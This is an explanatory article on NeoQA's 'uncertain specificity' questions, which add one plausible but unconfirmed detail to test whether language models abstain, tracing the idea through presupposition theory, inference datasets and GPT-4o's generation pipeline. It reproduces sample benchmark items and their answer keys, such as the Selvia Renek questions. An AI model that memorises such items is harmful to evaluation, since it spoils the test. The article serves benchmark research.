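# Questions with a plausible but unverified detail about fictional events: how they are written and how they test whether language models abstain

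## What these questions are and the ideas they rest on

An uncertain specificity question tests whether a language model declines to answer when a text doesn't give enough information. The writer takes a question that the text answers and adds one plausible detail, such as a place, a duration or a person's role, that the text neither supports nor rules out. The model receives only the text and the altered question. It should reply that the question can't be answered from the text, but many models answer it anyway. The name comes from *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the NeoQA benchmark of news articles and questions. The events in them are invented so that a model cannot rely on facts from its training.

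### One question in three versions

In one of NeoQA's storylines, a food blogger called Selvia Renek publishes an investigative piece about a restaurant's suppliers, which spreads on social media under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. Three months later, while the local food trade argues over a new ethical certification program, Renek publishes an article doubting that the program is robust enough to address systemic issues. The parent question (the answerable question that a writer later alters) asks what whoever wrote the #SourcingScandal piece questioned about the program. Answering it requires identifying Renek from one article and finding her doubt about the program's robustness in another.

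Each altered version keeps nearly all of this wording and adds one element. In the first, the question is what the author questioned about the program's cost. Glockner and colleagues class it as a false-premise question because it assumes something that the text contradicts. In the second, which is the uncertain specificity question, the question is what she questioned about the program's ability to address exploitative labor practices.

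NeoQA is multiple choice. The model picks from seven options: the parent question's answer, five distractors (wrong but plausible options) and "Unanswerable". Both altered versions keep the same seven options, and the correct choice for each is "Unanswerable". A free-text reply should be more exact. If the premise of the cost question really is false, the helpful reply is a correction that Renek did not question the cost. For the labor question, a correction would be as unfounded as an answer, because the articles don't indicate whether the premise is true. A careful reader can say that Renek doubted the program's power over systemic issues and that the articles don't mention labor practices.

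Both versions also include a tempting wrong answer. In the labor question, it is the parent question's answer, which looks right because "systemic issues" could easily include exploitative labor. In the cost question, it is a distractor about high costs falling on smaller vendors. The articles do report that worry, but they attribute it to a caterer called Mariel Drentoff.

### Confirmed, refuted and open

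What separates the two altered questions is how a detail stands to a text. Call the context *K*: the text that a model receives and must answer from, here a set of news articles. Let *d* be the added detail written out as a statement, for example "Renek questioned the program's ability to address exploitative labor practices". Then:

- *K* confirms *d* if *K* implies *d*.
- *K* refutes *d* if *K* implies not-*d*.
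- *K* leaves *d* open if it implies neither.

A detail *d* is open when someone could write two complete stories that both agree with every sentence in *K*, with *d* true in one and false in the other. Renek, for example, could spend a paragraph of her article on underpaid farm workers in one story and never think of them in the other. Whether a detail is open depends on what *K* contains, so adding an article to *K* may confirm or refute an open detail. It cannot make a confirmed or refuted detail open, because the larger text still implies everything *K* did.

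Researchers in natural language inference, the task of judging what follows from a sentence, have long used the same three-way split under the names entailment, contradiction and neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, had about 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, the workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave the example of a caption about two dogs running through a field. Given that caption, it is definitely true that there are animals outdoors, definitely false that the pets are sitting on a couch, and possibly true that some puppies are running to catch a stick. The "might be true" caption is much like an uncertain specificity question, because it adds details (the dogs'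 age and the stick) that fit the scene but that the original caption neither confirms nor rules out.

Two points from that project carry over to NeoQA. First, "implies" covers more than logical deduction. The workers had to judge by the caption and by what they knew about the world, and common sense and physical laws still hold in NeoQA. Second, people agree least about the middle category, neutral. When other workers relabelled about 57,000 of the pairs, Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

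Bowman and colleagues also point out that whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. For example, a sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts one saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic only if both are about the same sinking. Whether a text refutes a detail can therefore depend on an unstated assumption of this kind.

NeoQA's cost question has this weakness. The articles printed with it report that Renek questioned the program's robustness and wanted more community participation, but they do not report that she kept quiet about cost. They refute the premise only if the reader assumes they list every doubt she raised. By the definition above, the premise is open, like the one in the labor question, so the label "false premise" looks wrong. The instructions that Glockner and colleagues gave their human annotators contain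 a clearer pair of examples, about a one-on-one session that a sports psychologist, Liana Frey, holds with an injured footballer. One altered question credits the session to somebody else, which the text refutes. Another describes it as having repeatedly included guided meditation, which the text leaves open.

### What a question takes for granted

The added detail works because the question assumes it instead of asking about it. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes presuppositions as information that speakers mark as taken for granted, as opposed to the main content of what they assert. Particular words and constructions trigger them. "The Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago" presupposes that the country has one, and "stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes earlier stockpiling. Presuppositions also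 tend to remain when a sentence is turned into a question. Someone who asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" is asking whether the knave did it, but takes for granted that somebody did.

Belnap and Steel (1976) define presupposition more precisely for questions. A question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on questions). The labor question has a true answer only if Renek did question the program's ability to address exploitative labor. Belnap and Steel, like most theorists since, treat a denial of the presupposition as a "corrective answer" rather than a direct one.

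Philosophers have argued for over a century about what happens when a presupposition fails. Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false because it contains the false claim that there is such a king. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence is neither true nor false. A reader can use either view to answer a false-premise question, but neither applies when the reader cannot tell whether France has a king. An uncertain specificity question puts a model in that position. In ordinary conversation, a hearer would often go along with the assumption as if it were true, which linguists call accommodation.

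### Three reasons for having no answer

A model abstains when it declines to answer because the context does not settle the question. Glockner and colleagues use the word "deflect" for this. NeoQA contains three kinds of item for which abstaining is the right response, each created in a different way.

| Item | What changes | The premise | What a reader can truthfully reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent question | Nothing | Confirmed | The answer |
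| Insufficient-evidence question | The context loses a fact that the answer needs | True in the storyline | The articles lack the needed fact |
| False-premise question | The question gains a detail that clashes with the context | Refuted | A correction |
| Uncertain specificity question | The question gains a detail that the context does not settle | Open | Nothing here shows whether the detail is true |

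A missing fact is harder to distinguish from an open premise than the table suggests. If someone deletes every article that reports Renek's doubts about the program, the parent question becomes an insufficient-evidence question. But the remaining articles also no longer show that she questioned anything about the program, so the premise becomes open too. The two types can still be distinguished by the outline behind each NeoQA storyline, a numbered list of single-sentence facts from which both the articles and the questions derive. The outline confirms the premise of an insufficient-evidence question, even though the trimmed context does not. For an uncertain specificity question, the outline itself leaves the detail open, so any set of articles faithful to it does too. Glockner and colleagues can therefore treat such a question as unanswerable whichever articles they pair it with.

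Broader work on abstention mostly has no separate category for the open premise. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count as abstention any response that refrains from directly answering, including one that expresses uncertainty or points out what is unanswerable in the prompt. They list six scenarios that call for abstention, which they describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, underspecified context and underspecified intent. The labor question fits none of these well. A "false premise" requires an incorrect statement, and nobody can show that this one is incorrect. "Underspecified context" is closer, but Kirichenko and colleagues define it as a case in which more information would make the question answerable. More information about Renek's article might just as well show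 that she never mentioned labor, which would leave nothing to answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a related criticism, that recent benchmarks fix a question's category once, from the question alone, regardless of which model is answering. With an open premise, the question alone is not enough to determine the category for any model, because the same words may be answerable from a different set of articles.

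### Where the idea came from

Altering an answerable question until it has no answer goes back at least to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) presented in *Know What You Don't Know*. In earlier datasets, either every question had an answer in the passage or the unanswerable questions were easy to spot. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. The workers' tutorial showed how to edit an answerable question into an unanswerable one, using a question about what decentralization is according to the United Nations Development Programme. The passage answers that question, but not the edited version, which replaces the Programme with "the local government".

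When the computer systems of the time wrongly answered one of these questions, roughly half of their answers matched the plausible phrase the worker had marked, and the same was true of people.

Rajpurkar and colleagues then inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions at random and sorted them:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Other neutral (the paragraph implies no answer) | 24% |
| Entity, number or date swapped | 21% |
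| Antonym used | 20% |
| Phrase mutually exclusive with something that has an answer | 15% |
| Negation added or removed | 9% |
| Answerable after all (an error in the data) | 7% |
| Condition that nothing in the paragraph satisfies | 4% |

Rajpurkar and colleagues compare their task to sorting statements into entailed, contradicted and neutral, but they apply those labels to whether a certain phrase answers the question, not to the question's premise. The 24% therefore should not be equated with uncertain specificity. Their example of "other neutral" asks who discovered the plague bacterium *Y. pestis*, given a passage about what caused the Black Death. Someone did discover it, so the passage merely lacks the name, and by the distinctions above this is a missing fact. The tutorial's local-government question is closer to uncertain specificity, since the passage leaves open whether the local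 government has any account of decentralization. SQuAD 2.0 therefore contained open-premise questions but had no category for them.

*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) made premises a subject of study in their own right. It used Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, many of them paired with a Wikipedia page that does not answer them. Two of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen unanswerable who, what and when questions. They agreed that 30 were unanswerable because of an unverifiable presupposition, as with a query about the stock symbol for Mars candy (Mars is not publicly traded). Who, what and when questions make up about 69% of the set they drew on, so they estimated the overall share of questions with this problem at about 21%. The sample is small and the agreement moderate (a kappa of 0.586), but it shows that people ask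 questions with unsupported premises without any benchmark designer prompting them. In 19 of the 30 cases the assumption came from the question word itself, as it does in NeoQA's "what did she question about…".

Kim and colleagues wanted systems to explain why a question was unanswerable by saying "we could not verify that" its presupposition holds, and never that it is false. They chose this wording because the system had only one document to go on. A page may contain no stock symbol for Mars even though one exists, and another page might confirm it. They add that texts seldom state negative facts, so a document will rarely refute a presupposition even when it is false. Raters preferred these explanations to a bare statement that the question was unanswerable, but the explanations were hard to produce automatically. The best system was right 79% of the time when deciding whether a page supported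 a given presupposition, while always giving the more common verdict would have scored 78%.

"Could not verify" covers both refuted and open premises, which is reasonable when the goal is an honest reply to a search query. Asai and Choi (2020) used a stronger term, "false premise", in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, where they annotated 800 unanswerable questions in six languages by cause. Citing Kim and colleagues, they define a false-premise question as one based on incorrect presuppositions.

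Glockner and colleagues split the class into two types in 2025. From 839 parent questions, NeoQA derives 2,879 false-premise questions and 2,952 uncertain specificity questions. The question writer is told to contradict the record for the first type, and to add a possible detail that the record cannot confirm or deny for the second. Kim and colleagues had to be careful because missing information might appear on another page. Invented events remove this difficulty. No other page could give Selvia Renek's views about labor practices, so the outline can serve as everything anyone could know about her.

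## How the invented storyline is made, and why invented events are used

Suppose a question writer works from a real newspaper report that a minister resigned after meeting the party leader. The writer asks why the minister resigned "after a two-hour meeting". The report doesn't say how long the meeting lasted, but other newspapers may have, and a model's training data may include them. If the model answers, nobody can tell whether it missed that the report doesn't give the length or had learned elsewhere that the meeting did last two hours.

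Questions with a missing fact have the same problem. Glockner and colleagues take an example from HotpotQA, a collection of two-step questions about Wikipedia articles. The question asks how far the parish containing Shenley Hall is from central London. Answering it requires knowing which village the house is in and how far that village is from London. If the context gives only the distance and the model still answers correctly, it may have learned the location of the house in training, or it may have picked the only distance in the context.

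Glockner and colleagues tested how many news questions GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could answer from memory. They used 1,548 questions from June 2022 to January 2024 from RealTimeQA, a series of weekly multiple-choice news quizzes, and collected another 660 that ran to September 2024. They gave the model each question with its date and four options but no article, and required it to choose an option even if it had no information about the event.

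GPT-4 Turbo did better on older news. Its accuracy fell sharply for news from around March 2023 onward, although OpenAI gave December 2023 as the end of its training data. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the training data stops covering some sources before the official date, but concede that the later quizzes may also have differed in difficulty. Even on the newest questions, accuracy stayed above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some options. A model trained in 2026 could have learned the news behind all of these quizzes, so the result may not hold for newer models.

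Questions about invented events can stay fixed, which is an advantage over two other ways around the problem. A benchmark built from very recent news works only until developers train the next models. A benchmark that changes its questions regularly avoids that limit, but its scores may then change from one year to the next because the questions changed.

### Building a storyline

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all of NeoQA. It first produced 20 news genres, 20 kinds of event in each genre, and ten one-sentence summaries for each kind, none containing a name. The researchers drew 15 of these 4,000 summaries at random. One of them describes a pop-up restaurant that serves fusion desserts, and it became the basis for the storyline about Selvia Renek.

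Each storyline has ten events. GPT-4o writes them in order, with the earlier events in view, by repeating these steps:

1. From a one-sentence summary of the event, the model drafts ten sentences, each stating one fact.
2. It adds up to two sentences of further detail after each of the ten, limited to what a reporter could know at the time. The result is the outline, which has 20 to 30 sentences. In the restaurant's first event, for instance, a sentence about the pastry chef's workshops comes just before one about the tent where she held them and one about the recipe cards she gave out.
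3. It compares the outline with earlier events and corrects contradictions with as few changes as possible.
4. It lists every new name in the outline, and a program looks each one up in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia has a match, the model invents another name, and this repeats until the search finds nothing. The model then puts the new names into the outline.
5. It writes a knowledge-base entry for each new person, place, organization or other named thing. Renek's entry gives her date of birth, height, eye color and degree. After every event in which she appears, the model adds a sentence about her part in it.
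6. It proposes a varied set of next events, and the program draws one at random. The model then turns that summary into three versions, of which only one can happen, and the program draws again. The winning version becomes the summary for step 1.

The researchers set the model to vary its output freely when generating fictional content and to give its most probable output when checking that content.

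The second draw in step 6, among incompatible continuations, is meant to make the story less predictable. Even with new names, GPT-4o might retell a real scandal, and a model that had learned about the scandal could then guess how the story continues. In one continuation that wasn't drawn, the restaurant, Amber Glaze Delights, suspended operations for an internal audit after the first accusations. Each draw changes the story fairly little, though, because the three versions must keep the same topic, main character, date, tone and level of impact, and all of them come from the same model.

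Glockner and colleagues also keep the events small and ordinary. They rule out science fiction and fantasy, discourage events of national or global importance, and ask the model to avoid words like "groundbreaking".

A Wikipedia search catches well-known names but can miss a real restaurant or a minor official. Some real-world details also remain, on purpose or by oversight. For example, the pastry chef gets her ideas from travels across Asia and Europe, and her signature dessert is a panna cotta. During the consistency check, the model may leave a contradiction in place if removing it would change the plot too much. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that the storylines may contain many inconsistencies and that their experiments ignore them. Such inconsistencies would matter for uncertain specificity questions because an outline that contradicts itself can both confirm and refute the same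 detail.

### From outline to articles

GPT-4o next writes about each event as four invented newspapers: one sensational, one objective, one progressive and one conservative. For each newspaper, it selects three different sets of sentences from the event's outline and turns each set into an article. This is meant to imitate how real news organizations emphasize different parts of the same event.

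The model uses the selected sentences and background from the knowledge base to write a headline and two to four paragraphs. It then corrects the article in two rounds. In the first, it deletes factual claims that neither the sentences nor the knowledge base supports, or rewrites them as rumor or speculation. In the second, it checks the selected sentences one by one and adds any detail missing from the article. The model isn't given the newspaper's profile in either round, so a newspaper's preference for drama no longer affects what the article includes.

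One finished article, from the conservative newspaper, covers the backlash against Amber Glaze Delights. It reports Renek's blog post, the 2,000 social media posts that followed within a day, a petition and a boycott. It also describes Renek as Varentian, a detail from her knowledge-base entry, and gives the company's founding year as 2023, the kind of fact such entries contain.

The researchers know which outline sentences went into each article, so they don't need to read the articles to assemble a context that contains or lacks a particular fact. This works only if each article contains all of its selected sentences and nothing from the other outline sentences, which the researchers had to check separately.

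The finished world contains:

| Element | Number |
|---|---|
| Storylines | 15 |
| Events | 150 |
| Outline sentences | 3,174 |
| Named people, places and other entities | 393 |
| News articles | 1,800 |

Each event has about 21 outline sentences and 12 articles. The articles are short, averaging 356 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Glockner and colleagues used three storylines to choose the wording of their prompts and kept the other twelve for testing.

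### What a fiction leaves unsettled

The minister's meeting had a definite length, whether or not anyone published it. But Renek's article about the certification program consists only of what GPT-4o wrote about it, so if the outline leaves out a detail, there is no true answer for a model to guess.

Philosophers describe this by saying that fictions are incomplete. A standard example is the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, the police detective in the Sherlock Holmes stories, which the stories leave unsettled. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, offered an influential account of what makes something true in a story. He used the idea of a possible world, a complete way that things could be. Take the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and keep those that differ least from our own world. A statement is true in the fiction if it is true in all of the worlds that remain.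 (In a second version of the account, the comparison is with the world as the author's community believed it to be.)

Lestrade has a blood type in all of these worlds, so it is true in the stories that he has one. But his blood is type A in some worlds and type O in others, so no particular type is true in the stories. Likewise, Renek raised the issue of exploitative labor in some worlds and not in others, so neither answer is true in his story. Lewis's account is close to the two-story test for an open detail, but he adds the condition that the stories should resemble the real world as far as the text allows.

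That condition explains how readers fill gaps. It is true in the Holmes stories that Holmes has two nostrils, even if none of them mentions it. NeoQA also relies on common sense, so a reader can treat a detail that the articles omit as confirmed if it is practically certain in ordinary life. The question writer therefore needs a detail that is possible but not expected.

The labor question is somewhat ambiguous by this standard. Many real schemes for ethical food sourcing include rules on working conditions, so a reader may think it quite likely that Renek raised them. "Unanswerable" is still the right choice, because the storyline doesn't imply that she did. A detail with no such support, such as whether she wrote the article in a café, would make a clearer test.

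Readers may also draw conclusions from who is supposed to be telling the story. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, wrote that a storyteller normally pretends to be telling the truth about things he knows, and he counted this telling as part of the story. In NeoQA the pretended tellers are journalists, but the writer of each article received only some of the sentences about the event and was told to add no other facts. If an article doesn't mention an attack on labor practices, that is therefore poor evidence that Renek made none. The same inference can be sensible with a real newspaper, where a journalist might be expected to mention such an attack.

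In *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, García-Carpintero surveys objections to Lewis's account and argues that it survives them if developed along the lines of the postscripts. The debate is largely about how unstated things become true in a story, but the case for using invented events depends only on the more modest point that some things in a story remain unsettled.

It also needs the outline to be the whole record, which is true only with two qualifications. First, the knowledge base contains facts that the outline may lack. For example, Renek's entry lists her hair as auburn. The model that writes the uncertain specificity questions is given the outlines but not these entries, so it could add "auburn-haired" to a question as an unconfirmed detail even though her entry confirms it and an article might mention it.

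Second, a later event may settle a detail that was open at the time of the question. The writer of a question dated to the fifth event sees the outlines of only the first five events. Glockner and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by giving the model only articles dated no later than the question. Anyone who reused the question with articles from all ten events would have to check whether the later articles settle the detail.

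### How well invention isolates the questions

If a model can't know anything about these events, it should do no better than chance without the articles. Glockner and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 Turbo a random sample of 250 two-step and time-span questions with no context. Time-span questions ask how much time passed between two points in the story. The researchers reduced the options to four and removed "Unanswerable", so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.4% on the time-span questions, but 53.6% on the two-step questions.

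The researchers read the questions that the model had answered correctly and found no obvious clues to the answers. They hypothesize that the synthetic text helps the model choose correctly. GPT-4o wrote the questions and options, so the correct option may be the most likely continuation for a model that has learned similar word probabilities. They add that a clean separation between fictional and real knowledge is unrealistic.

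Two of the three printed examples suggest that ordinary reasoning helps too. One asks for the name of an installation by an artist who adapted to guidelines on sustainable materials. The answer, "Rebirth in Motion", hints at reuse, while the option "Echoes of Harmony" does not. Another asks which problem, mentioned by a clinic administrator, a data-sharing app could reduce. The correct option is about shortages caused by slow detection of norovirus hotspots, and the other three are about privacy, encryption and recruiting privacy experts. A person who had never seen the articles could get this one right, because only the correct option sounds like a clinic's problem. The remaining example asks by what percentage voter turnout rose in a pilot program, and nothing in the question points to the correct answer, 35%.

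Time-span questions offer fewer clues of this kind, since their options are just lengths of time. The researchers also discarded 196 of them because GPT-4o could answer them with some or all of the evidence missing. They did not filter the two-step questions this way.

A model can't remember invented events, but it can still guess well about them. This mainly makes the answerable questions a weaker test, because a model can get credit without using the articles. On an uncertain specificity question, the parent question's answer is wrong, so guessing it can't raise the model's score. It may lower the score if an option that looks right without any evidence is harder to reject.

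Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, built a similar world to study how models memorize facts during training. They also used GPT-4o, which wrote 100 short premises, each prompted by a year and some random words for variety, and expanded each premise into a sheet of people, places, events, times and reasons. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents in the style of news, social media, encyclopedias, corporate manuals and blogs. The premises are separate rather than a sequence of events like NeoQA's, and the questions are all supposed to have clear answers, so none of them tests abstention. But FictionalQA has a safeguard that NeoQA's two-step questions lack. GPT-4o tried to answer each of the 7,500 questions without the source document. For their experiments, the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong, which left 3,036 after they removed duplicates.

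Even these questions were partly guessable once they became multiple choice. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got about 31% of them right before training on any of the documents, while random guessing would get 25%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute this to poor distractors (wrong options). In one question about who discovered a phenomenon, only one of the four options is a person's name. The blind check couldn't reveal this problem because GPT-4o had answered in its own words.

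They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text. Its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about those events, and almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on questions about the events it had not seen. The researchers conclude that the model mostly learned general patterns in the generated documents, and perhaps a few individual facts. If NeoQA's storylines also share patterns, training on some of them could make a model better at guessing the answers in another.

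Developers could also train a model on the test storylines, which are as available to them as real news once published. Glockner and colleagues therefore released NeoQA in encrypted form, with the key next to the download and a license that forbids sharing altered versions. Encryption keeps the readable text from programs that collect web pages for training, but it can't stop someone from decrypting the articles and posting them elsewhere.

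## How a question writer adds one unconfirmed detail

GPT-4o writes NeoQA's questions as well as its articles, following prompts that Glockner and colleagues published in full.

### The parent question

A parent question joins two outline sentences through a bridge entity, a person or thing that appears in both. In the #SourcingScandal question, the bridge entity is Selvia Renek, whom the question identifies only by her investigative piece.

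GPT-4o works through all 55 combinations of events in a storyline (45 pairs and 10 single events). For each combination, a program randomly picks two named entities that occur in both events. The model looks for pairs of sentences about each entity, then writes a question and a short answer. The answer must be the only one that fits all the outlines up to the date of the question.

The writer must also compare every detail in the question with the two chosen sentences and drop or generalize any that those sentences don't establish, even if it is true elsewhere in the outline. For example, the writer may not call somebody an artist unless the two sentences identify them as one, or credit someone with creating a thing if the sentences establish only that the person announced its creation. An uncertain specificity question deliberately includes one detail that the two sentences don't establish.

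Finally, the model writes five distractors, using material from the outline where it can, and explains why each is plausible but wrong. One distractor in the Renek question is about a mentorship initiative for smaller vendors, which a representative of the local culinary guild actually proposed.

The altered questions keep these options, and the model alters the parent without access to the distractors, so none of the options in the labor question mentions labor. A tested model might use this mismatch to choose "Unanswerable" without checking what Renek wrote.

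### Rules for the added detail

To alter a parent question, GPT-4o receives the question, its answer, the two sentences and every outline up to the question's date. Glockner and colleagues give it these rules, here in shortened form:

1. Take a key piece of information from one of the two sentences and make the question more specific.
2. Add only a detail that is possible according to the two sentences and all the outlines.
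3. Add only a detail that none of those sentences confirms.
4. Make the detail substantial enough to need checking, and avoid details that are very likely.
5. Otherwise keep the question as close to the parent as possible, and ask for the same information.
6. Add only one unverified detail.

The model must discard any question whose detail might not meet these standards. It may write several questions from one parent, and the finished dataset has about 3.5 questions per parent.

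Readers might take a detail for granted even if the story never confirms it, such as Holmes having two nostrils. The rule against very likely details excludes such cases, but it sets no threshold, so GPT-4o has to judge when a detail is too likely to use.

Adding only one detail makes a wrong answer easier to interpret. If a question contained both an unconfirmed detail and a refuted one, it would have a false premise, and a model's error wouldn't show which detail it had missed. Keeping the rest of the wording the same also helps. When a model answers the parent correctly and then gives the same answer to the altered version, the added detail is nearly the only thing it can have overlooked. The labor question departs slightly from the parent's wording by dropping "ethical" from "ethical certification program", but this is harmless because it makes the question less specific.

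### Eight kinds of detail

The prompt includes examples of eight ways to make a phrase more specific:

| Kind of detail | Original phrase | More specific phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Role | a criminal of the ring | a lookout |
| Characteristic | a car | a red sports car |
| Narrower category | a person | a child |
| Location | a park | a national park |
| Time | at night | at 9 PM |
| Quantity | several books | three books |
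| Direction | headed away | headed east |
| Duration | waited | waited for an hour |

The examples are a little imprecise. "A red sports car" adds two details, the color and the type, though the limit is one. "A national park" is more a kind of park than a location. Glockner and colleagues use a clearer example in their instructions for human annotators, in which the evidence describes a man only as a doctor but the question calls him a cardiologist.

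In most of these examples, the new phrase covers fewer cases than the old one. This is one of several relations defined in natural logic, a method of reasoning directly from the wording of sentences. *NatLogAttack* (2023) maps these relations to entailment, contradiction and neutral. Replacing "dog" with the narrower "poodle" gives a neutral statement, which corresponds to an open detail. Replacing "cocker spaniel" with "poodle" gives a contradiction because no dog is both.

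A narrower phrase can still be confirmed in a negative sentence. According to the outline of the restaurant's first event, the organizers are considering a mobile version but have confirmed "no specific plans". If a writer changes this to "no specific plans for its route", the phrase is narrower, but the outline already implies it. Linguists call negative contexts like this downward and ordinary positive statements upward.

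For *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019), crowdworkers made 15,339 new sentences by, for example, adding modifiers or substituting narrower words. Of these, 8,160 (the downward examples) followed from the original sentences, and 7,179 (the upward examples) did not. Other workers then judged the pairs, and the researchers found that some were difficult even for people. A question writer who only narrows a phrase will therefore sometimes produce a question that the text still answers.

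### Traces that the method can leave

People asked to write neutral sentences also tend to add details, and these details can reveal the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that neutral sentences in the photo-caption dataset by Bowman and colleagues were associated with superlatives, clauses giving a cause or purpose, and modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "popular". The dataset's instructions may have encouraged this, because their neutral example adds the purpose clause "to catch a stick". Clues of this kind were enough to classify about two thirds of the dataset correctly.

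A sentence's length can also hint at its label. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests, notes that neutral sentences tend to be the longest because workers can write one just by adding a detail that the original text doesn't state. The researchers asked workers to keep lengths similar across the three labels.

The NeoQA prompt has no such instruction. In the Renek example, the parent question has 19 words, the false-premise version 22 and the uncertain specificity version 24. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but a model trained on thousands of these questions could learn to reject the longer ones without reading the articles. Glockner and colleagues advise against training on NeoQA because a model could learn the characteristics of its questions.

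### Changing a number, a role or a place

The published outline of the restaurant's first event shows how small changes affect a question. The questions in this part are illustrations and don't come from NeoQA.

The restaurant, Amber Glaze Delights, filled its first week of reservations within 24 hours of opening. According to another sentence in the outline, local cultural organizations were interested in hosting events with it. A parent question could be, "What was the topic of the events that cultural organizations wanted to host with the restaurant that filled its first week of reservations within 24 hours?" The answer is the history and evolution of traditional desserts.

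In the outline, the launch also drew over 500 visitors, with lines around the corner of Calder Square. A second parent question could describe the square as the place where over 500 people came to a restaurant's launch and ask what it is known for. The answer is frequent cultural events and pop-ups.

| Wording in the outline | Wording in the altered question | Status | Can the text answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
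| within 24 hours | within 36 hours | Confirmed | Yes |
| within 24 hours | within 12 hours | Open | No |
| within 24 hours | only after two days | Refuted | No |
| over 500 visitors | over 400 visitors | Confirmed | Yes |
| over 500 visitors | about 600 visitors | Open | No |
| over 500 visitors | 450 visitors in all | Refuted | No |

Changing "within 24 hours" to "within 36 hours" leaves the question answerable, because anything that happens within 24 hours also happens within 36. Changing it to "within 12 hours" makes the question unanswerable, because the last table could have gone in the third hour or the twentieth.

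The same test works for any number. Let *S* be the set of values that the text allows and *D* the set that the altered wording allows:

- The text confirms the detail if every value in *S* is also in *D*.
- It refutes the detail if *S* and *D* have no value in common.
- It leaves the detail open in all other cases.

For the launch, *S* contains every whole number from 501 up. "Over 400" is true for all of them, "450 in all" for none, and "about 600" for some, perhaps 550 to 650. To make the detail more specific, a writer has to lower the number after "within" but raise it after "over". A writer who assumed that any new number was unverified could choose "over 400" and mislabel an answerable question as "Unanswerable" in the answer key.

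The size of the change also matters. "Within 23 hours" is open by this test, but it is so likely that it breaks the rule about substantial details. "Within ten minutes" is also open, but a reader may reasonably doubt it because a reporter who knew of such a rush would be unlikely to write "within 24 hours". The same goes for a launch with 5,000 visitors. A moderate change avoids both problems.

A question writer can also add an unconfirmed detail to a person's role. Dorian Vex, a retired chef, said at the launch that the restaurant's pavlova reminded him of his grandmother's recipes. In July he suggested adding an educational component to the certification program. A parent question could ask, "What did the retired chef who was reminded of his grandmother's recipes suggest adding?" Calling him a "retired pastry chef" adds an open detail. His retirement would confirm "former chef" and refute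 "chef at the start of his career".

Before adding a detail such as a location, the writer has to check more than the two chosen sentences. In one outline sentence, the pastry chef Lanika Syrell taught visitors to make a saffron and matcha mille-feuille. In another, travels in Asia and Europe inspired her menu. Suppose the parent question asks what inspired the menu of the chef who taught visitors to make the mille-feuille, and a writer adds that she taught them "in a tent next to the restaurant". Neither sentence mentions a tent, so the detail looks unverified, but a third sentence confirms it by placing the workshops in a tent adjacent to the restaurant. "In a tent behind the restaurant" would be neither confirmed nor contradicted, because "adjacent" doesn't specify which side.

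### Two positions for the detail

In all these illustrations, and in the example about the sports psychologist Liana Frey, the detail is in the description that picks out a person, place or thing. Frey's parent question is about the purpose of the one-on-one session held by the person who saw a player's decision about her future earnings as a sign of maturity. The answer is that Frey held the session to address the player's worries about another injury and help her regain confidence. The altered version adds that the session repeatedly included guided meditation, and the parent's answer would still be correct if that were true.

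In the labor question, the detail is part of what is being asked. Even if Renek did question the program's ability to address exploitative labor, the articles wouldn't show what her criticism was. She might have thought that inspectors would never speak to farm workers, or that the penalties were too low. Her general doubt about systemic issues might extend to labor, but nothing in the articles shows that this was her criticism on that subject.

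The context *K* and the detail *d* together imply the parent's answer *a* when the detail is in the description, but normally not when it is in the thing asked about.

A model can correctly choose "Unanswerable" for the labor question because it finds no answer about labor, without checking whether Renek raised the subject. The answer to the meditation question is present, so the unconfirmed detail is the only reason to abstain. Putting the detail in the description therefore tests more directly whether a model checks a question's assumptions.

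A stronger objection to the scoring is that the rest of the description already identifies Frey's session, so a helpful person might well answer and ignore the meditation. The best reply would be that, if this is the session the asker means, its purpose was to address her worries about another injury, but the articles don't mention meditation. NeoQA has no option for that reply, and it counts the parent's answer as wrong. The annotators' instructions are equally strict and allow an answer only if the evidence fully supports it.

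Real search queries contain both kinds. Besides the assumptions that came from question words, as in the labor question, Kim and colleagues found ten that came from "the", which typically introduces a description, and one that came from a verb like "realize", which presupposes that what follows it is true. The NeoQA prompt doesn't specify where in the question the detail should go, and each model's published result combines all its uncertain specificity questions, so the results can't show whether one position is harder.

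### The false-premise prompt and a leftover line

GPT-4o writes false-premise questions from the same parents, using a separate prompt with the same inputs. Here it has to contradict key information in one of the two sentences with something that can't be true at the same time. Glockner and colleagues want the contradiction to be easy to miss, and they suggest three methods:

- change only a person's last name
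- change a property, such as the age of a building
- replace a thing with another of the same kind, such as a cocker spaniel with a poodle

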